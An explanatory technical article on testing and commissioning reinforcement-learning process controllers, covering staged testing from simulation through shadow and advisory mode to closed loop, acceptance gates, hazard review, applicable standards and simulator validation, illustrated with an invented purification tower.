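# Testing and commissioning learned controllers with simulators, digital twins and shadow mode

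## Learned controllers in a plant and the order in which they are tested

A learned controller is a program that runs an industrial process using a rule that engineers fitted with machine learning instead of writing by hand. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, mostly on a simulated process, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts its rule to increase that reward. Commissioning means bringing new equipment or software into service. Engineers commission a learned controller in stages because a wrong valve position can wreck a pump or injure someone. They test it on a simulated plant, then with the real control system, then beside the running process, before letting it move valves without anyone approving each move.

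Few learned controllers complete the whole sequence of tests. Paz Ramos and Busboom (2025), in *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries*, found that most had been tested only in simulation, and the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry. There is therefore much more literature on the early stages of testing than on the late ones.

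### How process control works

A control loop has three parts. A sensor measures a quantity, such as the liquid level in a vessel. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, which in a process plant is usually a valve, applies the correction, and the next measurement starts the loop again.

Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, name two kinds of feedback control as the most popular in chemical plants. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control computes the correction *u* from the deviation *e* between measurement and setpoint:

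$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The three *K* values are gains that an engineer tunes. If a vessel has a level setpoint of 50% and the reading has been 54% for five minutes, a proportional gain of 2 opens the outlet valve by 2 × 4 = 8 percentage points. The integral term accumulates the error over time, so an integral gain of 0.1 per minute adds 0.1 × 4 × 5 = 2 points. The derivative term responds to the speed of change and adds nothing while the level is steady. The valve opens by 10 points in total.

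Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will behave over a future time window, and an optimiser searches for the actions that best meet an objective within the stated constraints. MPC can trade off the settings of several valves, which a single PID loop cannot do, but its performance is limited by the accuracy of its model.

In a refinery or chemical works, these loops run in a distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes how a supervisory controller sends setpoints to field controllers around the plant and collects data from them, while the field controllers drive the valves and motors. Loops can be nested, with one supplying another's setpoint, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Operators monitor the loops on screens, change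 setpoints and can switch a valve to manual control.

The safety instrumented system sits alongside the DCS and has its own sensors, logic and final elements, such as shut-off valves. Its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a fixed limit. NIST notes that it is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a control system failure does not disable it, but that some modern designs let the two communicate or combine them in one device. The safety system has to work whatever the learned controller does, so a plant with a combined design needs to check that the new software has no path into the safety functions.

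### Where the learned controller goes

Engineers can put a learned controller above the existing PID loops, where it writes their setpoints. The PID loops still handle fast control, and a poor decision reaches the valves only through loops whose behaviour is already known. Lademann and colleagues did this on an industrial energy system, using a controller that made a decision every 180 seconds, with local control logic below it. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) analyses that deployment.

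A learned controller can also write valve positions directly, as one did on a distillation column at the Japanese company ENEOS Materials. This gives it more freedom to improve on the existing control (whatever runs the process today, be it operators, PID loops, MPC or a mix), but its mistakes reach the valve without passing through a familiar control loop. A more modest use of machine learning is to choose only the gains of a PID controller. Devarakonda and colleagues treat such tuning as a research field separate from learning the actions themselves.

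Practitioners have tended to favour modest uses of learned controllers. In *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, Badgwell and Bartusiak thought the technology unlikely to replace PID or MPC. They saw more promise in using it to tune controllers, advise operators during upsets (disturbances that take the process well outside normal operation) and manage plant-wide disturbances such as the weather. Imubit, which sells learned controllers to refineries and other process plants, says its product runs within limits that plant engineers set, either on top of existing advanced control where a plant has it or directly on the DCS.

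Wherever it sits, a learned controller is hard to review the way engineers review ordinary control logic. Hand-written logic might contain a line that closes the feed valve when the level passes 70%. A reviewer can read that line and know what it will do at every level. The rule in a learned controller is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. Even a small network that reads 20 measurements, passes them through two layers of 64 units and outputs two valve positions has 5,634 adjustable numbers. A reviewer could read all of them and still have to run the network to find out what it does when the level is 69% and the feed is cold.

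*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) compares a learned controller with nonlinear MPC. MPC handles constraints explicitly and plans ahead, while the learned controller outputs a single action, gives no information about later decisions, and does not handle constraints explicitly. The paper therefore uses learning only to choose the parameters of an operating recipe and its PID loops, so that an engineer can still read the control structure.

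Some tools try to explain a network's decisions, but *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, says it is an open question whether these tools are adequate for industrial control. Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at Dow, said in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that an operator who cannot explain what such a system is doing has to turn it off.

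Engineers cannot check the network by reading it, so they have to rely on testing for much of the assurance that reading code gives them elsewhere. Testing provides weaker evidence, because good behaviour at 40% and at 60% does not prove good behaviour at 69%. Engineers can and should still review the code around the network line by line, since it is ordinary logic that clips the network's commands to permitted values and switches the network off when something fails.

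### The sequence of tests

The published sequences follow the same general order. CISA advises operators to begin on infrastructure built for testing, where crude models allow quick repetition, then to use realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop (physical control hardware wired to a simulated plant), and only then to test in production. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for the liquid cooling of data centres, plans to move from simulation to a physical testbed, then to a period in which the plant only logs the controller's actions, and finally to supervised control of a non-critical part. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook whose examples are communication networks and drones, adds a step before the live system, a replay on a digital twin (a model of a particular installation that its owners keep up to date with data).

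A process plant adds the formal acceptance tests that it requires of any control system. The full sequence then looks like this.

| Stage | Who acts on the real plant | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Existing control | Does the rule work on a model of the process, including upsets too dangerous to stage? |
| Control system tied to the simulator (virtual commissioning) | Existing control | Do commands, limits, timing and the return to existing control work in the real or emulated control software? |
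| Factory and site acceptance tests (FAT, SAT) | Existing control, apart from brief checks by engineers on site | Does the delivered system match its specification, and have the installers connected it correctly to this plant? |
| Shadow mode | Existing control; the plant logs the learned controller's proposals and nobody acts on them | What would the controller do with live data, with all its noise, gaps and delays? |
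| Advisory mode | Operators, who see each proposal and decide whether to enter it | Is the advice usable, and how does the plant respond when people follow it? |
| Limited closed loop | The learned controller, in a narrow range, with operators watching | What happens when the controller's own actions shape the next measurements it receives? |
| Full closed loop | The learned controller, across its whole operating envelope | Does performance last through changes of season, feed and equipment? |

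The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which the controller may act and the range of actions it may take. The safety instrumented system stays active at every stage.

Each stage produces evidence about something different, as the third column shows. *From Data to Valves* (2026), on heating and cooling valves in buildings, proposes five levels that make this explicit. A comparison in a simulator is evidence about the simulator's version of the process, and metrics on stored data are evidence about how the control rule relates to those data. Only an active pilot gives evidence about outcomes, and a claim of savings also needs separate certification. A plant manager who hears that a controller "saved 12% in testing" should therefore ask which level the number came from.

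*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software upgrades for embodied agents, such as robots, first in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and then in shadow deployment. The sandbox caught 60% of the detected faults, and the shadow stage caught the other 40%. One class of fault, instability when the software retried a failed action, appeared only under live timing. The split would surely differ in a chemical plant, but live timing can also expose faults there that a sandbox misses, because live data arrive late, out of order or not at all in ways that a test environment seldom reproduces.

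A learned controller must meet a written condition, called a gate, before it moves from one stage to the next. *BALLAST* (2026) proposes a security tool for water systems that keeps changing the control configuration to frustrate attackers. The tool is not a process controller, but operators still need evidence that they can trust it at a new site. It spends 14 days in shadow mode and may leave only after its model's tracking error has stayed below 0.1 for seven consecutive days. It then works for 14 days with doubled safety margins and must complete 5,000 changes without a violation. The fastest permitted rate, one change every 240 seconds, allows only 5,040 changes in that time, so the tool must run at nearly that rate throughout to pass. In *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), the gate is a statistical test that can return no verdict when the evidence is unclear. The plant then stays on its fallback, the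 PID or MPC control that takes over whenever the learned controller is off.

Real projects do not follow this sequence strictly. Engineers often use the simulator from virtual commissioning during the factory test, so those stages overlap, and a controller that fails any stage goes back to an earlier one. Neither *LC-Opt* nor *BALLAST* has a separate advisory stage. Such a stage is hardly practical for a controller that acts every few seconds, since no operator could approve each move.

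The names for these modes are also used inconsistently. One Imubit page describes validation in "advisory mode", in which the software recommends and operators decide. Another uses "simulation mode" for the period when staff watch the recommendations before automated control begins, and a third uses "advisory mode" in almost the same sentence. In *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025), "advisor mode" is a replay of historical data in which nobody carries out the advice. Some firms call advisory mode "shadow mode", and *From Data to Valves* comes close to doing so when it counts shadow results as evidence about "the advisory". Asking who sees the proposals and who moves the valves is more useful to a buyer than relying on the label. If operators have been entering the proposals, the controller has already influenced the plant's record, so the record can't be used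 to compare the controller with "what the operators would have done anyway".

### An invented tower for worked numbers

The example plant here is a purification tower, invented along with its figures to make the arithmetic of testing easier to follow. Steam heats a liquid mixture at the bottom, the lighter part boils and rises, and the heavier part collects at the base and flows out. A learned controller directly sets the positions of two valves, one on the steam and one on the liquid leaving the base. Two PID loops supervised by operators previously did this work and remain as the fallback.

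The controller must keep the liquid level at the base of the tower between 30% and 70%. The outlet pump may run dry if the level is too low, and the liquid obstructs the rising vapour if it is too high. Both limits lie inside the levels at which the safety instrumented system shuts the tower down.

The controller decides every 15 minutes, which makes 96 decisions a day and 35,040 a year. In advisory mode, an operator on an eight-hour shift would see 32 proposals, few enough to consider one by one. A serious upset, such as the loss of the feed pump, happens on average once every two years, or once in about 70,000 decisions. If each upset lasts four hours, it spans 16 decisions, so about one decision in 4,400 is made during one. Records of the tower's ordinary operation therefore contain very little data on serious upsets.

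The learned controller acts only every 15 minutes, so it can respond too late to a sudden change. Suppose the feed stops just after a decision, with the level at 50% and falling by 2 points a minute. The level reaches 30% in ten minutes, five minutes before the controller acts again. Even a perfect rule would be too late, so the DCS needs faster logic to detect the fall and hand the valves back to the PID loops.

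## Deciding limits and acceptance criteria before testing starts

The tower needs logic that returns its valves to the PID loops when the feed stops. Before the first test, the project team should decide and write down the level at which that logic acts and every pass mark the controller must meet.

Suppose a team tracks ten independent measures of a controller that is no better than the PID loops, and each measure has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so a team that picks its measure of success after the trial could report a success that often. Picking the end date afterwards has a similar effect, because stopping when the figures look good is like running several trials and keeping the best. This can happen without dishonesty, because the team has spent a year on the project and its excuses for a bad week (a dirty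 heat exchanger, a new operator) may well be true.

*Annex 22*, a draft from the association of medicine inspectorates PIC/S, would add an annex on AI to the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Under the draft, an expert in the process defines the acceptance criteria, and the company approves them before acceptance testing begins. The company should justify any departure from the test plan and any test data it leaves out. It should also record how many times it has used the test data. This is sensible because a team that keeps retesting on the same data will probably pass eventually.

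The draft also requires the criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. Consultant Sachin Bhandari notes in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that a company then needs a measured baseline for the people doing the job today. For the tower, that means a year of records on steam, purity and level under the PID loops, collected before any operator sees the learned controller's advice.

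### The operating envelope and the fallback

Engineers might set the tower's operating envelope so that the controller acts only while the base level is between 40% and 60%, the feed flow is within 10% of normal and every sensor it reads is working. The controller may then set the outlet valve between 30% and 50% open, and the steam valve between 45% and 55%. The level band is narrower than the tower's own limits of 30% and 70%, so the fallback has some margin when it takes over.

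PIC/S asks that the description of a model's intended use cover "all common and rare variations" in its input data. This requirement is a useful check on a controller's operating envelope. For each rare condition, either the team tests the controller in it or the DCS takes over the valves when it occurs.

The fallback also needs a specification. It should state what takes over, how quickly, and from what valve position, since a PID loop that starts from its own stale calculation can jolt the valve. The PID loops will take over when conditions are worst, just as the tower leaves the envelope. Their good record in normal operation is weak evidence that they can bring it back, so the team has to test them from the edge of the envelope. If operators are part of the fallback, they need practice. CISA and its partner agencies warn that people who rely heavily on an AI system may lose their manual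 skills.

### Reviewing hazards with the worst possible action

In a hazard review, engineers and operators go through the equipment and ask what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what would stop it. They cannot rule out any command by reading a neural network, so they should assume that the network will send the worst command the DCS would accept, at the worst moment.

The tower's outlet valve is normally 40% open and drains the base at 2 points a minute, which is why the level fell at that rate when the feed stopped. If flow is proportional to opening, a fully open valve drains 5 points a minute. The feed still adds 2, so the level falls by 3 points a minute and drops from 50% to 30% in under seven minutes, well before the controller's next decision. If the DCS limits the valve to 50% open, the outlet drains only 2.5 points a minute, so the level falls by half a point a minute and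 the same drop takes 40 minutes.

More steam boils more liquid out of the base. Suppose opening the steam valve to its permitted maximum removes another half point a minute. With both valves at their worst settings, the drop takes 20 minutes. Reviewing the valves one at a time would miss this combined effect.

If the feed is also lost, the level falls by 3 points a minute and reaches 40%, where the DCS hands over to the PID loops, in 3 minutes 20 seconds. The PID loops then have another 3 minutes 20 seconds before the level reaches 30%. The two faults should not be treated as independent, because losing the feed gives the network measurements that were rare or absent in its training data, and those may cause the bad command.

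The worst action can be a moderate one. If a controller switches the outlet valve between 30% and 50% at every decision, the level moves by 7.5 points each way and stays inside the envelope, but the valve moves 96 times a day and sends a surging flow to the equipment downstream. An output that stays frozen for hours while the feed slowly changes also breaks no limit at first.

The controller's permissions in the DCS determine what it can send, regardless of the range of actions it used in training. If its account can also write to alarm settings or to the switch that selects the fallback, the review has to include those writes.

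The reviewers then check that the safety instrumented system would work through all of this. For each automatic shutdown, they list the sensor, the logic and the valve, and mark anything the learned controller also uses. If the controller and the shutdown share a level sensor, a drifting reading can cause a control error and also prevent the shutdown. If they share a steam valve and it sticks, neither can close it. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, covers this separation between control and protection. On site, engineers can test the separation by triggering each shutdown while the controller commands the opposite.

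### Four kinds of criteria

Safety criteria cover harmful events, such as a level going outside 30–70% or a shutdown failing to act. They are absolute, so no saving in steam should offset a breach.

Criteria for correct function concern the software and its connections, such as whether the DCS rejects a command of 51% or detects a reading that has stopped updating. Engineers can repeat these tests as often as they like and should expect the same result every time, so the usual threshold is a 100% pass rate.

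Performance criteria concern the benefit and are statistical, because steam use varies from day to day under any controller. Each one needs a baseline, a period and a margin. CISA's guidance contains a fictional business case for AI that predicts generator failures. It sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but gives no baseline period or trial length. It also requires false alarms to be "rare", which people could interpret very differently.

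Usability criteria cover whether operators can understand a proposal in the time available and switch the controller off without looking up how. Their approval of individual proposals is not enough. Bhandari describes a drug company's AI tool that rated the seriousness of manufacturing incidents. Staff approved each rating because it looked reasonable on its own. The company later compared several months of ratings by site and found that one site's incidents were always rated medium or low, because the tool had not been trained on that site's data. The tower's team could guard against this by setting separate criteria for each type of feed and each season, much as PIC/S allows different criteria for different subgroups of data.

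### A gate for each stage

Suppose the tower used 200 kg of steam per tonne of feed in the year before the project, and 98% of hourly samples met the purity specification. The team could then write these gates.

| Stage to complete | Measure | Threshold | Minimum duration | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Level in simulated upsets | Never outside 30–70%, unless the PID loops also fail in that upset | 500 upsets and one simulated year | Process engineer |
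| Virtual commissioning | Return to the PID loops after a deliberate fault | Within 10 seconds, moving no valve by more than 2 points | 200 faults and an unbroken 72-hour run | Control engineer |
| Factory and site acceptance tests | Items on the test list, including every safety shutdown on site | All pass | The full list, however long it takes | Control engineer and safety engineer |
| Shadow mode | Proposals that arrive on time and within the permitted ranges | 99.5%, or at most 14 failures in 2,880 | 30 days | Process engineer |
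| Advisory mode | Proposals that operators accept, or reject with a reason, before the next is due | 95%, with an explanation for every proposal they call dangerous | 42 days, covering every shift team | Operations manager |
| Limited closed loop | Level; unplanned returns to the PID loops; steam; purity | Never outside 30–70%; at most 4 returns; at most 202 kg per tonne; at least 98% of samples | 60 days | Plant manager and safety engineer |
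| Full closed loop, first review | The same four measures | The same limits on level and purity; at most 24 returns; at most 194 kg per tonne | 12 months | Plant manager and safety engineer |

The numbers are invented, and a real team would have to justify each of its own. The test periods are also far too short to reveal much about serious upsets. If a serious upset happens about once every two years, a 30-day trial has about a 1 in 24 chance of including one, so most of the evidence about upsets has to come from simulation.

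The team that trains the controller should not see the 500 simulated upsets beforehand, or it may tune the controller to pass them. PIC/S proposes the same separation for test data, with access controls and a log of who has opened the files. The vendor can present results at any gate but should not sign them off, since its payment may depend on whether the controller passes.

The team also has to decide in advance what happens after a failure. For instance, if the level leaves its limits during the limited closed loop, the controller could return to shadow mode until the team finds the cause, and the 60 days would start again. The simplest rule is to count every breach, including any blamed on the weather, unless the safety engineer grants an exception in writing.

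### Repairing a vague criterion

Project documents can easily include a criterion like "The controller performs as well as operators," which doesn't specify the operators, measure, conditions or length of trial. Suppose the tower's four shift teams average 190, 198, 202 and 210 kg of steam per tonne, and the controller uses 204 kg. The vendor can claim that it passed because it used less steam than one team, and the plant manager can claim that it failed because it used more than the other three.

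A repaired version might read:

> After correction for feed composition with the attached formula, the tower uses at most 202 kg of steam per tonne of feed over 60 consecutive days in limited closed loop, compared with 200 kg in the 12 months before the project. At least 98% of hourly samples meet the purity specification, as in those 12 months. The base level always stays between 30% and 70%. All hours count except those during planned shutdowns.

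The allowance is 2 kg because the controller's narrow range at this stage leaves it little room to save steam. A saving is not required until the first review of the full closed loop. The level has its own sentence because an average would hide an upset. Any plausible four-hour upset, however severe, would be too small to see in a year's average steam use per tonne.

### Official texts and their legal force

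The joint guidance that CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners published in December 2025 comes closest to the tower's situation. The agencies describe a sequence of tests, from crude models through hardware in the loop to production, and note that virtual controllers can speed up testing where physical effects don't matter. They suggest that buyers ask what the vendor's own tests covered. They also say operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the system's outputs fall below performance or safety limits.

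The agencies also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays, and warn that trouble can escalate before operators notice it. All of the guidance is voluntary, and it does not ban such control. The narrow valve ranges and the automatic return to the PID loops are one way to follow this advice, though a cautious reader could argue that the tower should stay in advisory mode. The guidance gives no figures for how long to test or how well a controller must perform. The agencies concede that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT systems and that AI may not meet the safety standards of industrial plants.

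The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for acceptance tests is IEC 62381, *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024). Its third edition, issued in July 2024, defines requirements and checklists for the factory and site tests that demonstrate a system meets its specification. A project can build its own test plan from the checklists in the annexes. Because the tests check a controller against its specification, it could pass every item and still mishandle a loss of feed if nobody had specified that case. The Estonian standards body's catalogue lists no directive or regulation attached to IEC 62381. Like IEC 61511, the standard binds a plant where a law, permit or contract requires it.

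The main publication on AI and functional safety is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It describes risk factors and methods, and its scope includes the tower's arrangement, in which conventional safety functions protect equipment that AI controls. As a technical report, it informs engineers but imposes no requirements. A three-part technical specification, TS 22440, is to follow. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. The second part gives guidance, and its scope in ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* also includes conventional protection around a system that uses AI. The third part, which gives worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed voting on it in April 2026.

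The draft Annex 22 would apply only if the tower made a medicine or its active ingredient. Its examples mostly concern models that classify things, such as products to accept or reject, so applying it to valves takes some interpretation. It covers models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. A trained network with fixed weights can meet that description. The draft would exclude a controller that keeps learning on the plant from critical uses.

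That exclusion may be relaxed. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the draft. The questions for its summer workshop, listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, include how the annex could accommodate adaptive models. The inspectors aim to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, according to *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026). In early November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft.

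Once final, the annex will join a guide that interprets the law on medicine manufacture. The binding principles are in Commission directives, as Neary (2026) explained for the Irish regulator in *General Regulatory Update*. So none of these texts by itself binds the owner of an ordinary chemical tower, but the owner and vendor can make the gates binding between them by writing them into their contract.

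## Building a plant simulator and checking it against the plant

The tower's controller must first pass 500 simulated upsets and a simulated year, and the results are only as reliable as the simulator. A dynamic simulator computes how a process changes over time in response to actions and disturbances. Engineers usually size equipment with steady-state models, which give only the conditions at which the process settles.

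The simulator also has to be fast. If training takes a million decisions, a controller making one every 15 minutes on the real tower would need 28.5 years. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time would cut that to ten days, but one running 20 times faster would still take 17 months.

### Three ways to build a simulator

Engineers can build a simulator from physical laws, mainly the rule that whatever builds up in a vessel is what enters minus what leaves. With normal feed and steam, the level *L* in the base of the tower follows

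$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 2 - 0.05\,v$$

in percentage points per minute, where *v* is the opening of the outlet valve in percent. At 40% open the two terms cancel and the level holds steady. A model of the whole tower has many such equations, for heat and for each substance at each height.

Few teams need to build a simulator from scratch. GlobalSpec's *Advanced Control Unleashed*, a process control handbook, describes software that turns a steady-state design model into a dynamic one once engineers add vessel volumes, pump curves and pressure drops. They then add details of equipment, valves and measurements. *LC-Opt* lists the components of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system in a structured text file. Software converts the list into Modelica, a language for physical models, and compiles it into a program. The program takes in control actions, weather and server heat, and returns the next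 state in the format that reinforcement learning software uses.

A physical model needs equipment data, physical properties and engineers who know the process, and the engineers' time is the main cost. Some of its parameters, such as how dirty a heat exchanger has become, are not given in any drawing. In *Digital Twin and Smart Automation for Bitumen Extraction Process*, Soesanto (2024) fitted such parameters to industrial data using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next values to try. A physical model can give sensible answers for conditions the plant has never recorded, but only if its equations include everything that matters under those conditions. For instance, a model that assumes a tower's trays always work equally well will not predict that, at low steam flow, liquid can leak down through the holes in the trays and spoil the separation.

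The second method is to fit a general formula to the plant's records, without explaining why the process behaves as it does. The formula may have three adjustable numbers or, if it is a neural network, many thousands. Such a model runs quickly and takes less engineering time. However, it needs records in which the inputs changed, and changing them on purpose disturbs production. *Reinforcement Learning (RL)-Based Process Controller Design* (2023) notes that in many practical situations engineers have only step-test data or a simple linear model. If the tower's outlet valve stayed between 35% and 45% open all year, a model fitted to that year's records will still predict the level with the valve 80% open, with no warning that the records don't support the prediction.

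Hybrids keep the physical balances and fit the uncertain parts. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give a simple model of a heated room:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{o} - T}{R} + Q$$

*T* is the room temperature, *T*ₒ the outdoor temperature and *Q* the heat from radiators, people and sunlight. The equation is an energy balance, and engineers can estimate the heat capacity *C* and the insulation *R* from the building's logs. Another kind of hybrid adds a neural network that predicts the physical model's remaining error. Hybrids need both kinds of expertise, though usually less data than a purely fitted model. The physical balances hold under all conditions, but the fitted part is reliable only within the range of its data, so switching off a neural correction outside that range is safer.

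Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an openly adversarial debate in building research. Some researchers expect machine learning to replace physics-based simulation, and others object that fitted models are hard to interpret and explain little. A hybrid of the two is the sensible choice for the tower, because the flows and levels follow from simple balances, while the efficiency of the trays is hard to calculate but can easily be fitted to data.

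### What a design model leaves out

A design model usually assumes that valves go exactly where the controller sends them. Suppose instead that the tower's outlet valve sticks until the command differs from its position by more than 1 point, then jumps. A valve error of 1 point moves the level by 0.05 points a minute, or 3 points an hour. Because the controller's small corrections have no effect until the valve jumps, the real level rises and falls in a slow cycle that a simulator with ideal valves would not produce.

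Sensor readings are noisy and late. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes a learned controller for a device that confines hot plasma with magnets. In an ideal simulation, the controller kept the plasma's vertical position within 1 millimetre of the target. The researchers then added random errors of about 2 centimetres to the position readings and a delay of 2 milliseconds. The controller stayed within safe limits, but the vertical position oscillated moderately. The tower's operators get a purity sample only once an hour, so three of every four decisions rely on an old sample. If the simulator supplies the current purity at every decision, the controller will train on information it won't have at the plant.

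The DCS also reads its sensors and runs its loops at fixed intervals, known as scan times. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that a controller's sampling time differs from the simulator's time step, so software has to keep them synchronised. A simulator of the tower that advanced in 15-minute steps could not be used to test a loss of feed, because the level would fall past both the handover point and its lower limit within a single step. The simulator should advance in steps of about a second, with the learned controller acting on every 900th step.

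The simulator also needs the plant's existing control loops, with their real tuning and limits on valve travel, and the automatic shutdowns at their real settings. Without the shutdowns, the controller could let a simulated level pass the point where the real tower would trip, then bring it back and earn a good reward. It would then learn to rely on a recovery that the plant's shutdowns would prevent.

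### Checking the simulator step by step

Some checks on a simulator need no plant data. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents on recovering a simulated chemical process from faults, runs 178 automated tests on its software and simulator, including checks that the simulator accounts for all the material during leaks and feed changes. According to the paper, these checks support the simulator's numerical consistency but do not establish that it matches an industrial plant.

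To check the simulator, the team needs something to compare it with. EPRI's *Simulator qualification plan*, written for nuclear training simulators, allows data from the plant itself, data from a similar plant, results from engineering codes, or a best-estimate judgement. Some of these are much stronger evidence than others, so the team should record which one supports each part of the model. In *Simulator FAQs*, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission call it fundamental to set criteria, collect data, compare the data with the criteria and act on deviations. They also list insufficient test scope and fidelity criteria among the main problems they see.

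To check the simulator at steady state, the team picks several periods when the plant ran steadily at different feed rates, gives the simulator the same inputs and compares its results with the plant's. *A Methodology for CHF Prediction in VVER Rod Bundles* (2022) did this for a reactor model, running it for 2,000 simulated seconds and comparing it with measurements from the Kozloduy nuclear plant in Bulgaria. The calculated thermal power equalled the plant's 3,000 megawatts, but the paper says the secondary circuit's transient behaviour needs care.

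For example, if the base vessel in the tower model is twice the real size, every steady flow and temperature can still be right. But when the feed stops, the simulated level falls by 1 percentage point a minute instead of 2, and takes 20 minutes to reach 30% instead of 10. In the simulator, a controller that acts every 15 minutes would seem able to prevent a breach that it would miss on the real tower.

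**Step responses.** Engineers move one input on the plant, hold it there and record what follows. A standard formula describes many such responses with three numbers:

$$y(t) = y_0 + K\,\Delta u\left(1 - e^{-(t-\theta)/\tau}\right) \quad \text{for } t \ge \theta$$

The gain *K* is the final change divided by the size of the step, the dead time *θ* is the delay before the response starts, and the time constant *τ* is the time it then takes to reach 63.2% of the final change. Suppose engineers open the tower's steam valve by 2 points. The temperature near the base starts to rise after 4 minutes, has risen 1.9 °C after 24 minutes and settles 3 °C above its starting value. The gain is therefore 1.5 °C per point and the time constant is 20 minutes. If the simulator gives 1.4 °C per point and 26 minutes, its gain is 7% too low and its time constant 30% too long, perhaps because the model contains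 too much liquid. The level keeps moving after a step in the outlet valve, so the team compares the slopes instead.

Soesanto followed a similar order. He set the parameters from steady-state simulations and examined how the results changed when he changed a parameter by 5%. He then fitted the same three-number formula to the model's responses to step changes in feed rate, dilution water and two withdrawal flows, and tuned the parameters again.

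**Replay of held-out periods.** The team sets aside some weeks of records before fitting the model, then runs the simulator from the starting state with the recorded inputs from those weeks. The simulator gets no corrections from later measurements, because a model that receives the true level every 15 minutes can look accurate just by predicting no change. If the feed meter reads 1% high, the error in the simulated level grows by 0.02 points a minute, reaching 0.3 points after 15 minutes and 29 points after a day. Even a good model can therefore only pass a level replay of an hour or two, but temperatures that settle by themselves allow longer runs.

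A usual error measure is the root mean square error, where *ŷ* is the simulated value, *y* the measured one and *n* the number of readings:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

Average absolute error and RMSE are not enough on their own to judge a simulator. Suppose that, out of 96 readings taken 15 minutes apart, the simulator is wrong by half a point in 92 and by 10 points in four consecutive ones. The average absolute error is 0.9 points and the RMSE is 2.1, but a reader could not tell from either figure that the simulator was badly wrong for an hour. The team should also report the largest error and the average signed error, which shows whether the simulator runs consistently high or low. The held-out weeks need to include feed changes, because almost any model can reproduce a quiet week.

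**Closed-loop comparison.** Finally, the team connects the simulator to a copy of the existing PID loops, applies the recorded feed changes and compares the results with how the plant behaved. If the real level typically varies by 1.5 points around its setpoint and the simulated level by only 0.5, the simulator probably lacks noise or a sticking valve.

Random disturbances never repeat exactly, so this comparison is statistical. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), a study of factory models, gives a suitable method. A model is valid only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its difference from a reference lies within ±5% for average throughput and ±15% for waiting times. Suppose the tower's simulator uses 2% more steam than the plant, with an interval from −2% to +6%. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference, but this stricter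 rule fails the simulator because the true difference could exceed 5%. The factory study could run both its simulations and its reference model 100 times. A plant has only one operating history, so a team may need months of data to get a narrow enough interval.

### Tolerances from nuclear training simulators

The American standard ANSI/ANS-3.5 covers simulators that train nuclear plant operators. Elliott (1980) circulated a proposed revision of it in *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training*. The revision's tolerances are a useful starting point, and the right-hand column adapts them to the tower with invented figures.

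| Check | Proposed nuclear rule, 1980 | Possible rule for the tower |
|---|---|---|
| Critical values, which operators must watch continuously or which feed the safety systems | Within 2% | Steam and outlet flows within 2%; base temperature within 1 °C |
| Other displayed values | Within 10%, or close enough not to detract from training | Within 10% |
| Drift at steady full power under automatic control | At most 2% in 60 minutes | At most 2% in 60 minutes at normal feed |
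| Response to a change | Expected direction, size and timing, without breaking physical laws | Gain within 10%; time constant and dead time within 20% |
| Alarms and trips | Occur when the plant's would, and at no other time | The same |

The nuclear proposal defines accuracy relative to full-power values. If a flow is at a quarter of its full-power value, a tolerance of 2% of the full-power value is 8% of the actual flow. The tower's team should therefore state its tolerances relative to the current value if the controller will work at low feed rates.

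A more serious difference is that the proposal covers simulators for training people. It asks that, within its tolerances, operators should see no difference between the simulator's control room and the real one. A neural network can respond to differences that no operator would notice, such as a temperature reading that is always a little too smooth, so a simulator good enough for training people may be too crude for training a controller.

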